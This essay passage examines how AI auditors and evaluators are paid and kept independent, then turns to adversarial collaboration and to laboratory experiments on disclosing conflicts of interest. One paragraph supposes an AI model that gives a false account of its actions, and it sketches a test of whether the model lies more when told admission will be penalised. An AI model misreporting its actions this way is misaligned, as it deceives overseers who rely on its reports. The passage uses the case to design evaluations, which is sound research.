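Most proposals assume that companies will keep paying their evaluators for some time, and aim to limit the damage. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the fullest set of rules. Its many authors come from evaluators, universities and other organisations, some of which would gain business from more auditing. The paper describes four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ in how much an auditor can see and how confident readers can be in the result.

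| Level | Length of audit | Rough cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods, income from several sources, published terms of engagement |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Stricter financial disclosure; someone other than the audited company pays |
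| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independent audit teams; probably government involvement |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult at best. The rule that someone else must pay therefore applies only to audits that nobody could yet carry out, and companies could follow all the near-term recommendations and still pay their own auditors.

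Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit and disclose any indirect stakes, such as those held through an index fund. Everyone else on the audit may own shares but should disclose them. They chose this compromise because many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies developing it, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors.

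Cooling-off periods would apply both to company staff who become auditors and to auditors who want to join a company. An auditor who hopes for a job has a reason to please the company even if it pays nothing for the audit. Where a long wait would exclude too many people, a recent employee could work as a subcontractor on one narrow technical question. Brundage and colleagues admit that a conflicted subcontractor could then do the real work under a lead auditor's name. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that seems to have improved financial audits.

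Auditing firms would also have to keep audits separate from consulting, since combining the two compromised Arthur Andersen. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for an auditor with easier terms.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to Brundage and colleagues, it bars pay that depends on the results and requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* that it also covers recusal. Adan and colleagues add that evaluators should control the scope and methods of the work and how they present the results. These conditions form part of a firewall, but they still let a company choose and pay its evaluator.

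Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) shows how an evaluator can apply such rules while charging the companies it evaluates. Apollo, which focuses on testing models for deception, generally asks for a fair market price and refuses work whose payment depends on the outcome. It takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of that company's evaluation. The published rules don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one client, so Apollo could follow them all and still depend on a company enough to be influenced by it.

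Apollo argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that charging for the work helps build a lasting profession, at least until better arrangements exist. An evaluator with paying clients is less exposed if donors change their minds. Whether that makes it more independent than METR depends on who is more likely to punish an unwelcome finding, donors or clients, and AI companies, as clients, have the more obvious motive.

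### The 2026 deadline

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards other ways of paying auditors. The possible sources of funding they list are insurers, funds run by regulators, businesses that use AI in high-stakes work, industry-wide levies and mixtures of these. They give particular attention to insurers and regulators. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk, so it has good reason to want an accurate audit.

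That argument works only for losses the insurer has to cover. Koivula and Tlaie, who also see a role for insurers, warn that AI risks may be too widespread to insure as easily as car accidents, and say that strong liability laws would have to come first. *Frontier AI Auditing* has two authors who work for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up that also funds AVERI, so its treatment of insurers deserves some extra scrutiny. The paper recommends no single model because evidence is scarce, although an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did test a change in who chose and paid pollution auditors.

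By early December 2026, legislators had taken several steps on AI audits. Illinois passed a law in July that will require large frontier AI developers, from 2028, to undergo yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk. California created a scheme in September to certify independent verification organisations, which check AI systems against set criteria, but it doesn't oblige any company to use one. Connecticut is piloting up to five such organisations. In Europe, the AI Office planned a July workshop on how independent and qualified outside evaluators should be, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

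According to Kalkar and colleagues, these state laws mainly govern which auditors qualify and when companies must use them. A compulsory audit prevents a company from refusing scrutiny, but if the company can still choose its auditor, the law also creates a market in which auditors compete for the company's approval.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators "employee-like" privileges inside their laboratories, and Anthropic later developed an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing findings already threaten these evaluators' independence. Where no law requires an assessment, the company decides whether to have one, and the Frontier Model Forum says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate".

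Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the payer from the evaluator through a fund that would collect the money, then select and pay qualified organisations. Their proposal resembles the AI Assessment Fund but would also cover businesses that adopt AI, because the risk from a model depends on how people use it. It came out in November 2026, so the search for a better payment model had produced another detailed plan by the deadline. Meanwhile, companies continued to, in the paper's words, "rush to ink agreements with their chosen evaluators".

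### Two funds that already take company money

AI companies already give money to outside researchers through at least two pooled funds. These funds pay for research but not audits, which makes them easier for companies to accept, because a grant for work on a new safety technique is unlikely to lead to a damning report on the company that paid for it.

The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund combines money from companies and philanthropies. Koivula and Tlaie cite it as a precedent because an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it independently at first, so the companies supplied money but did not manage the fund. Such an arrangement lasts only as long as the fund's sponsors keep it, and an industry body that can replace its fund's administrator can influence grants without voting on them.

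The UK AI Security Institute created the Alignment Project to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. The institute is part of the British government, so companies have less control over who makes the funding decisions. Grants are typically £50,000 to £1 million and may include computing power. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the project's fund, which totals more than £27 million. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, helps administer OpenAI's grant.

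OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects are selected. The timing supports this for the first round, because OpenAI's contribution paid for additional projects from a pool that experts had already reviewed. Later rounds are harder to protect, because an institute that wanted OpenAI to give again would have some reason to avoid projects the company disliked, even if nobody at OpenAI ever mentioned them. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, more than the 10% or 15% that would raise concerns about an accounting firm's dependence on one client.

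Companies also influence research by deciding which funds to support. OpenAI chose to support a fund for alignment research, on topics from cryptography to game theory. Even if it kept every promise about selection, economists who study job losses and evaluators who investigate its products could still lack a comparable source of money. A levy would help, as long as someone other than the companies decided how to divide it between topics.

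### What independence costs

A ban on company money would reduce funding more than the other reforms. When shareholders in Anthropic and OpenAI start to give their money away, METR will have to turn down donations from those who still work at a frontier AI company. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support a large system of assessors. When AVERI launched, it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14, even though it accepts donations from AI company employees. Pooled funds and levies avoid most of this loss because they keep the companies' money and change only who spends it.

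Strict rules also shrink an already small group of experts. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised evaluators and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI. METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo had 15 to 20. Former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so a rule against shareholdings may exclude them for years, including those who left over safety concerns. Training more auditors would ease the shortage, but people with recent experience inside a frontier AI company will always be scarce and usually have a conflict.

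Independence also takes time. Koivula and Tlaie accept that rotating assessors loses some of the efficiency of long partnerships, because each new assessor must learn how a company works. A fund also has to check that assessors qualify and assign one before testing can start. Evaluators already complain that companies give them too little time before a model's release, and a fund that took two weeks to choose an assessor could use up most of that time. Unless companies agreed to delay the release, the more independent report might come out after the model was already in use. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the system.

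## The case for having opponents test their claims together

An expert who takes no company money can still have reasons to resist the evidence. Someone who has argued for ten years that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that it won't, would lose face by changing sides. People who think money is only one source of bias, and often not the largest, want a remedy that tests the claim itself, regardless of who paid the expert. The main candidate is adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together.

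A Scottish judge took this view of bias to an extreme in 2005, when ruling against a lifelong smoker who had sued Imperial Tobacco. According to Bero and Grundy (2016) in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, the judge thought the company's well-paid experts were less biased than the smoker's unpaid ones, who had devoted their careers to the research. Such reasoning can make even tobacco funding look harmless, so the strength of the evidence for other biases matters.

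### Whether AI's critics are biased too

Victor Kumar replied to the philosophers' open letter in *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*. He accepts that journals should require disclosure, but argues that AI companies' money is a minor source of bias in philosophy. He says most work on AI ethics is already critical of AI, on subjects from mass surveillance to unemployment.

Kumar thinks career incentives explain much of this. Journals are more likely to accept an article that criticises AI than one that praises it, and funders give grants to philosophers who can describe an ethical problem that needs more research. He credits the point to Peter Königs, who argues in *The Negativity Crisis of AI Ethics* (2025) that the way the field is organised pushes its members to portray AI critically, and that readers should therefore be sceptical of the gloomy picture.

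Academics also have personal reasons to dislike AI. Chatbots have forced them to redesign their courses, and may lower the status of people who make a living from their intellect. Kumar borrows Paul Bloom's comparison of asking academics about AI to asking taxi drivers about Uber. On this view, a few enthusiasts with industry funding make the literature slightly less lopsided.

Disclosure would do little to counter such incentives, because nearly everyone in the field shares them. Readers who share a funder's outlook may not be suspicious of a declared grant. Kumar's example is the Mellon Foundation, a dominant funder of the humanities, which decided in 2020 to prioritise social justice in all its grants. He discloses that the John Templeton Foundation helped fund his essay, and says he is enthusiastic about AI but has taken no money from the AI industry.

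Craig Callender, who co-wrote the letter, replied in the discussion beneath his article with O'Connor that biased work can do great harm even when it is a small share of a literature. He argued that the tobacco industry's strategy worked even though public and nonprofit funders paid for most of the research linking cigarettes to lung cancer. He added that a few people, including Fred Singer, did much to spread denial of climate change, and that reports paid for by industry reached Congress, local commissions and the media. Kumar answered that he had only been disputing the idea that industry was flooding the field. He maintained that professional and social incentives distort philosophy more than industry does, and in the opposite direction.

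Callender is right that counting papers cannot show that industry money is harmless. A company that wants to delay regulation needs only a few credible philosophers to quote, even if most disagree with it. But the tobacco and climate change cases are famous because the funded minority was wrong and had powerful backers, so they show how much damage such a minority can do, though not how often this happens.

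Kumar's argument has a different gap, which is that he doesn't count the critical papers. Even a literature full of criticism may still be accurate. Researchers who study road accidents write little about the pleasures of driving, but that isn't evidence that their findings are wrong. Kumar himself accepts that the right amount of criticism depends on how harmful AI is. Opposite biases also don't reliably cancel out. A philosopher who exaggerates the harm from surveillance doesn't correct a company-funded forecast that understates job losses, so someone still has to check each claim.

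### Whether a strong opinion is a conflict of interest

Medical researchers have long argued about whether experts' prior views should count as conflicts of interest. Someone has an "intellectual conflict of interest" when their academic work could attach them to a point of view and so distort their judgment of a particular recommendation. In *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* (2023), Brems, Wagner and colleagues counted a guideline author as conflicted if they had written a study that the guideline reviewed, an editorial about one of its recommendations, or an earlier guideline on the subject.

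Of the 737 people who wrote 39 guidelines on heart and lung disease, 64% had at least one of these ties. No guideline reported that anyone had stepped aside because of them. Those who had written relevant editorials had mostly agreed with what their guideline later recommended. They may have written their own opinions into it, or the evidence may have supported them. Brems and colleagues did not measure whether the recommendations were biased, but such ties can damage trust either way. The main US society of family doctors refused to endorse a 2017 guideline on high blood pressure largely because of such ties.

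*A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of 206 articles took the view that non-financial interests can be conflicts of interest. This is weaker support than it sounds, because nearly half the articles were editorials, letters or other commentary, only six discussed actual instances, and people who reject the idea have less reason to write about it.

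Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025) defend the majority view in *Understanding "interests"*. They argue that the desire for status or recognition can influence behaviour strongly, perhaps more than money does, and that financial and non-financial interests are often intertwined. For example, a scientist who becomes famous for a theory may find it easier to get grants to study it.

Bero and Grundy object that counting opinions as conflicts draws attention away from money. If a disclosure form asks about religion, training, past experience and theoretical commitments, everyone has a conflict, and a payment from a drug company looks like one more unavoidable bias, even though researchers can sell their shares and can't undo their education. Money also tends to bias everyone who takes it in the same direction, while ambition can bias people either way, since both climate scientists and climate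 change deniers have become famous.

Rules against strong opinions can also be applied selectively. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of advisory committees at the US drug regulator, the FDA. Each time a committee excluded someone for an intellectual conflict, the decision went in industry's favour. No committee excluded an expert for supporting a drug or device.

Dennis Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest suggests that a researcher whose fame rests on predicting an AI catastrophe has a conflict, because recognition can be a secondary interest. A belief is not itself an interest, so someone who reached the same view by reading the evidence does not have a conflict just because they hold it firmly.

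Recusal may be a poor remedy even when the conflict is real. Bauer and colleagues note that the people with the fewest intellectual conflicts also tend to know the least about the subject. Bero and Grundy would keep experts with strong views and include others who disagree with them. Adversarial collaboration adds rules for how these opponents then test their claims together.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

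The psychologist Daniel Kahneman regretted the time he had spent on published critiques, replies and rejoinders, in which hardly anyone admitted an error. He wanted opponents to run experiments together instead. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman tried this in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (2001) and drew up a protocol from the experience. They called the method new, but the journal's *Erratum* (2001) credited Edwin Locke, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez with a similar collaboration published in 1988.

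Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a puzzle about a fictional woman, Linda, who is bright, outspoken and concerned with social justice. In earlier experiments, most people had thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman thought people were judging by how well Linda matched a stereotype. In a later version, people estimated how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Hertwig suspected that some had counted everyone who was either a bank teller or a feminist, in which case it would make sense for their number to be higher than the number of bank tellers.

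**The opponents begin by stating their disagreement in terms that both accept.** The psychologists Cory Clark and Philip Tetlock founded the Adversarial Collaboration Project, which helps scholars work with their critics and expects each side to describe the other's position in a way the other considers fair. Kahneman accepted that "and" could be ambiguous but denied that it had misled people in his experiment. This narrowed the dispute to a question that he and his opponent could test.

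**They then agree on a test and on what each result would mean.** Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" and predicted it would remove the error. Kahneman accepted the wording and predicted the error would remain. Mellers and colleagues recommend that each side say in advance which results would at least partly change its mind and how it would interpret an unwelcome result. A neutral arbiter records the answers so nobody can later misremember them. Clark (2022), in *Why and How to Collaborate with Adversaries*, also advises opponents to preregister the study by filing a public plan before collecting data.

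**The arbiter needs power.** Barbara Mellers was the arbiter and collected the data. Under the protocol, the arbiter controls the data, settles arguments over design and may publish with one side if the other refuses to cooperate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports a survey in which 29 participants in 13 projects gave advice. Many recommended an arbiter whom both sides trust and a written agreement that works almost as a contract. One arbiter analysed the data without knowing which experimental condition was which, to avoid favouring a side. Nobody whose project had been abandoned responded to the survey, so the advice comes from people for whom the method had worked.

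**Each side may propose one more experiment.** The protocol assumes that the first study will be inconclusive, because people who dislike a result soon think of reasons to doubt it. In the first Linda experiment, the error persisted with Hertwig's phrase. Participants had also estimated the number of high school teachers. Hertwig proposed dropping this extra item, and the error disappeared. Kahneman then proposed adding several extra items, and the error came back. Without the limit, the two could have continued indefinitely.

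**The opponents publish together, whatever the result.** The arbiter can write the introduction, the findings and the agreed conclusions. If the opponents still disagree, each adds a separate discussion of a length agreed in advance. Kahneman and Hertwig wrote separate discussions and still disagreed about why the extra items mattered. But Hertwig conceded that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman conceded that some conditions could prevent it.

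### Which biases it can catch

The protocol is most useful against slanted methods. Preregistration stops researchers from changing their plan after they see the data, but they can still choose a convenient plan at the start. *Keep your enemies close* (2022), a paper by Clark, Tetlock and two colleagues, warns that scholars can pick definitions that protect a favoured theory from ever failing. American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025), which Clark co-wrote, adds that preregistration doesn't require a team to include someone who will propose a different measure.

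Joel Morganroth could have preregistered every trial of heart drugs and still judged the drugs by patients' heartbeats. If he had needed the agreement of Bernard Lown, whose group looked at whether patients survived, the two would have had to argue about the measure before the trial began.

Similar arguments arise in AI evaluation. Suppose two evaluators disagree about whether a model that gave a false account of its actions was deceptive or confused. They could agree to repeat the task many times, telling the model in half the runs that it will be penalised if it admits what it did. The results would favour deception if the model gave false accounts much more often when threatened with a penalty, and confusion if the rates were equal. If the evaluators agreed beforehand how large the difference must be, neither could change the standard after seeing the results. Both would also have to approve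 the joint summary, which would make it harder for either to misrepresent the other's view or play down an awkward finding.

A joint study may also persuade more people. In *Adversarial Collaboration* (2021), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out that it is harder for readers to blame the result on the experimenter's bias, and for the losing side to say the experiment was done wrong.

### Which biases it misses

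Opponents who work together may miss a bias they share. A researcher at an AI company and a campaigner against the company may both benefit if people believe that AI will become enormously powerful. Kumar suggests that companies may fund research on existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) partly because it supports this belief. If the researcher and the campaigner designed a study of whether people could control AI that powerful, neither would have much reason to ask whether anyone was likely to build it. *Teams of Rivals* accepts that any team can keep its blind spots and that other scientists should still check its work.

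The method also leaves out questions that neither side raises. Two experts who disagree about whether AI will escape human control are unlikely to study the medical advice that chatbots give. A company that funds the collaboration could choose a dispute it expects to win.

The value of a joint test also depends on who takes part. Isch and colleagues suspect that scholars who doubt their own theories are especially reluctant to join. According to American Scientist, these scholars have an incentive to join because someone less committed to their view may otherwise take their place. But a weak stand-in could accept a bad test, and the absent expert could then reject the result.

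If a funded minority like the one Callender described received half the places in a joint study, the public might wrongly conclude that experts were evenly divided. An arbiter can make the test fair to both sides, but someone must first decide whether both positions deserve a test.

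## Whether disclosure makes advice worse in experiments

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in jars. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice than those who could hide it, and the people they advised earned less. The case for disclosure depends on experts giving the same advice whether or not they have to reveal who pays them. If AI experts behave like the advisers in this experiment, a disclosure rule could hurt the readers it is meant to protect.

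### The coin-jar experiment

The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each an adviser or an estimator. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, which held $18.16 on average. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. The experimenter shuffled the advisers' written suggestions every round, so advisers could not build a reputation with any one estimator.

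An estimator who came within 50 cents of the true value earned $5. Larger errors earned less, and errors of more than $5 earned nothing. Some advisers were paid on the same scale, which gave them a reason to be honest. The others had a conflict of interest, because they earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50. About half of these advisers had their pay arrangement disclosed to the estimator in a bold note under the advice. The rest had their conflict kept hidden.

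Every adviser also recorded a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate. The gap between this estimate and the advice shows how much the adviser exaggerated. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average results.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
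| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose their conflict of interest. Their advice was $3.32 above their private estimates when the conflict was hidden and $7.10 above when it was disclosed, a statistically significant difference.

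**Estimators corrected too little, though the evidence for this is weaker.** Disclosure raised the advice by $4.00, but the gap between the advice and the estimator's guess grew by only about $2.50, and that increase could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Estimators made significantly larger errors when they knew about the conflict. They also earned less, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

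The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice pushed their guesses towards the true average, but individual guesses became more scattered. Cain acknowledges that an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could have moved away from the right answer.

A second experiment removed this problem by using houses near the campus that had sold for $175,000 to $200,000. It matches the main study in Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers wrote out their disclosures by hand. According to Cain, advisers gave figures about $31,000 above their own estimates when the conflict was hidden and $52,000 above when they disclosed it.

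This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly more after disclosure, by about $14,000, but the advice had risen by about $19,000. Their earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house. When advisers disclosed that they had no conflict, nothing changed, so the act of disclosing did not by itself make advice worse.

In 2019 Sunita Sah repeated the main study from the 2011 paper by Cain and colleagues. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. But Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made advisees guess higher, make larger errors or discount the advice more. The advisers' exaggeration is therefore better established than the harm to advisees.

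### Why advisers exaggerate

An adviser who expects the audience to discount the advice may inflate it to compensate, which Cain and colleagues call strategic exaggeration. When they tested this for their 2011 paper, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure made it more biased. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that a smaller group made theirs less biased because they feared that a wary audience would dismiss an extreme figure. AI experts face the same choice. An industry researcher who expects suspicion might describe a model as safer than the evidence warrants, or might add caveats to seem fair.

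Another explanation is moral licensing, which means feeling freer to act in one's own interest after doing something creditable, such as admitting a conflict. An adviser may think that the client has been warned and can look after themselves. In another study for the 2011 paper, participants judged it less unethical to mislead someone with biased advice if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first. The study doesn't show that this attitude caused the exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment.

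Doubts about moral licensing also come from outside research on disclosure. The literature on the effect is large, and Donnelly (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, identified about 110 experiments in 53 papers that researchers could repeat online. One well-known experiment found that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity and cooperated less. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* describes repetitions of it with 105, 150 and 940 participants, none of which confirmed the effect.

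These failures make moral licensing a less secure explanation for why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure, but they don't undermine the finding itself, which Sah reproduced. The reason for the exaggeration matters in practice, because an expert who exaggerates to counter the audience's suspicion might stop if exaggerating damaged their credibility, while one who feels entitled to exaggerate might not.

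### Why advisees follow advice they distrust

A warning may fail because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students questions such as how many people lived in the United States, after suggesting an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Others read that it was random, or got a vague warning like those financial firms print. The students' answers followed the suggested numbers, and none of the warnings made a significant difference.

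Disclosure can also make people feel obliged to help the adviser. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments on this with 1,170 people. A "chooser" picked one of two dice to roll for prizes. Die A had clearly better prizes, and more than 90% of people preferred it when nobody advised them. But an adviser with a conflict won something only if the chooser picked die B.

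In the first experiment, 42% of choosers picked die B when the adviser's conflict was hidden, compared with 76% when the adviser disclosed it. Among choosers whose advisers recommended die B, those who heard a disclosure trusted their advisers less and were less pleased with their choice. They also felt more pressure to help them and more discomfort about refusing. Sah and colleagues compare this to meeting a beggar, where saying no becomes awkward once both people know what one of them wants.

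The table shows how many choosers took die B after an adviser recommended it. In the third and fourth experiments, the experimenters told the comparison groups about the conflict in a note.

| Experiment | Comparison group | Adviser disclosed in person |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Small prizes | Hidden conflict: 53% | 81% |
| 2. Larger prizes | Hidden conflict: 36% | 82% |
| 3. Note from the experimenters | Note: 52% | 84% |
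| 4. Adviser may know about the note | Adviser knew: 72%; adviser did not know: 47% | 92% |
| 5. Chooser decides in private | Hidden conflict: 15% | 59% |
| 5. Chooser decides in front of the adviser | Hidden conflict: 28% | 88% |
| 6. Only the adviser knows one of the prizes | Hidden conflict: 64% | 87% |

Larger prizes did not weaken the effect, although they were still worth only tens of dollars. The effect was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, and weaker still when the adviser didn't know that the chooser knew about it. Letting choosers decide in private also weakened the effect but did not remove it. In the fifth experiment, some choosers who had decided in front of the adviser could reconsider after the adviser left. The share choosing die B after a disclosure fell from 88% to 50%.

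The advisers in these experiments did not become significantly more biased when they disclosed their conflicts. In the first experiment, 77% recommended die B when the conflict was hidden and 88% when it was disclosed, a difference that could be due to chance. In the fifth, a smaller share recommended it when the conflict was disclosed. The choosers therefore did worse mainly because they followed bad advice more often. A rule that made advisers more honest would not fully solve that problem, but separating the disclosure from the conversation might.

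### Experiments in which disclosure helped

In the coin-jar experiment, estimators could not leave or punish a bad adviser. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, allowed both. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had 100 points, worth $10, and could put some into a risky asset. The investment doubled if the investor predicted a hidden number to within 10, and otherwise lost half its value.

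The adviser knew that the number lay between 26 and 50, so honest advice was 38, the midpoint. But if the investor put money in, the adviser earned a bonus of 40% of the number the investor predicted. Some investors could choose in advance to punish bad advice. If they chose to and then lost money, they gave up 10 points, and the adviser lost 25 if the advised figure was more than 10 away from the true number. That fine was slightly more than the 24.8 points an adviser could gain by persuading the investor to predict 100 instead of 38.

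| Condition | Average bias in advice | Investor's average error | Investor's earnings in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden conflict, no punishment | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| Hidden conflict, punishment possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosed conflict, no punishment | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosed conflict, punishment possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

In Church and Kuang's experiment, disclosure alone did not increase bias. Bias fell, though the drop could be chance. Church and Kuang think advisers wanted to appear fair so that investors would not refuse to invest. Without the option of punishment, 22% of investors refused after a disclosure, and none did when the conflict was hidden. Bias was lowest when investors knew about the conflict and could punish bad advice. Only 15% of them chose to punish, so the threat seems to have been enough to reduce bias. However, each condition had only 21 to 31 pairs,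 and the evidence for the main comparison was only moderately strong (p = 0.04).

In another laboratory test of financial advice, disclosure left the client no worse off and cost the adviser money. The advisers showed no sign of moral licensing or strategic exaggeration.

Disclosure may also help by making experts reluctant to take the money in the first place. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, told advisers how many dots were filled in on a large grid, while advisees saw only a small corner. In the first of three experiments, advisers could not avoid the conflict, and disclosure backfired as it had with the coins. With disclosure, the average advice rose from 29 to 92 dots too high, and advisees' average guess rose from 14 to 100 dots too high.

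Advisers in the next experiment could choose to earn $5 if the advisee guessed correctly to within 10 dots, or $10 if the advisee guessed at least 100 dots too high. The share who chose the conflicted $10 payment was 63% when their choice stayed secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the average bias fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of advisees with an accurate guess rose from 14% to 35%.

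A third experiment, with 248 pairs, confirmed this. Without disclosure, 39% of advisers took the conflicted payment, compared with 16% when disclosure was mandatory and 24% when it was voluntary. When disclosure was voluntary, every adviser who turned down the payment told the advisee so. Disclosure helped by reducing the number of conflicted advisers, but those who accepted the conflict exaggerated by about 140 dots whether or not they disclosed it.

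### Whether reputation keeps advisers honest

Advisers who depend on repeat business might behave better than students who never meet their clients. Deck and Tracy (2021) tested this in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* with 72 people and another set of coin jars. Clients saw two advisers' average star ratings, chose one adviser, and used that adviser's estimates to pick one of two jars. The adviser earned $0.75 for being chosen and another $0.50 if the client picked jar A. Afterwards the client learned the chosen jar's value, got a rough indication of the other's, and rated the adviser.

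Each extra star in an adviser's rating made a client about 32% more likely to choose that adviser. Advisers showed no systematic bias when the conflict was hidden, but when clients knew about it, advisers valued the same jar about 52 cents higher when it was jar A than when it was jar B. Clients did not penalize them for this. For any given pair of estimates, clients who knew about the conflict were more likely to pick jar A than clients who did not.

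Deck and Tracy conclude that reputation can control a conflict of interest and that disclosure can undo this benefit. The experiment had only 18 advisers in each condition, and 52 cents is about 3% of an average jar's value. Most of an adviser's income came from being chosen, so a larger conflict might have produced bias even without disclosure. Still, the result weakens the idea that disclosure is harmless as long as advisers have a reputation to protect.

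### Whether the favourable experiments made lying too obvious

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works in the laboratory only when it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They say that most professionals with conflicts of interest believe their own advice. For example, a doctor with ties to a painkiller maker may sincerely think that a patient needs the drug. Disclosing those ties warns the patient that the doctor might be biased, which is much less useful than proof that the doctor lied.

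Cain and Banker apply this to two experiments. In Church and Kuang's, advisers knew the number could not be above 50, and the rules punished bad advice automatically. In the other, Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers could build a reputation, but those advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and feedback often showed clients that the adviser had lied in the previous round. Cain and Banker also criticise experiments in which Sah found that disclosure reduced bias where professional norms put patients first. In some of these, medical advisers were asked to recommend a plainly worse option, while financial advisers could still claim to be sincere.

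Cain and Banker declared no conflicts of interest, but Cain had a stake in the argument because he was defending his own earlier findings. If Cain and Banker are right, other experiments should show that disclosure does harm when advisers can plausibly claim to be sincere. Deck and Tracy used coin jars so that advisers could make that claim, and disclosure did introduce bias, despite the ratings.

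But disclosure can fail even when the lying is obvious. Sah and Loewenstein told advisers the exact number of dots, so anyone who gave a higher number was lying, but disclosure still tripled the bias when advisers could not avoid the conflict. In most of the dice experiments, choosers could see that the adviser was recommending the worse prizes, yet disclosure made them more likely to comply.

Lying seems to matter to an adviser only when someone can detect and penalize it. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an automatic system did this for investors. Advisees in the dot experiment had no such system, and they could not check the advice themselves because they could not see the full grid.

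Cain and Banker's point about sincerity also limits how far Sah and Loewenstein's more hopeful results apply. An adviser who knew the exact number and chose the conflicted payment could earn it only if the advisee guessed far too high. An AI evaluator offered a company's contract can sincerely expect to stay objective, and so may see no reason to refuse. They might still turn it down to protect their reputation, but probably not because they recognise the danger of bias.

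### What exaggeration does to the reader's calculation

In the earlier calculation, a conflicted expert's "low risk" verdict should have raised a reader's confidence that the system was low-risk from 50% to 58%. Suppose that having to disclose the conflict makes the expert more willing to reassure, and raises the probability of this verdict on a high-risk system from 0.7 to 0.85.

Out of 100 low-risk and 100 high-risk systems, the expert still calls 95 of the low-risk ones "low risk", but now calls 85 of the high-risk ones "low risk" too. Only 95 of those 180 verdicts are right, so the verdict should raise the reader's confidence that a system is low-risk from 50% to 53%. A reader who knows about the conflict but not about the extra exaggeration will still raise it to 58%, which is too high.

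A reader who knew about the exaggeration could correct this belief but could not recover the lost information. The expert now warns about 15 of the 100 dangerous systems, down from 30. The remaining warnings are also weaker evidence. A verdict of "high risk" should now lower the reader's estimate of the probability that the system is safe to 25%, rather than to 14% as before.

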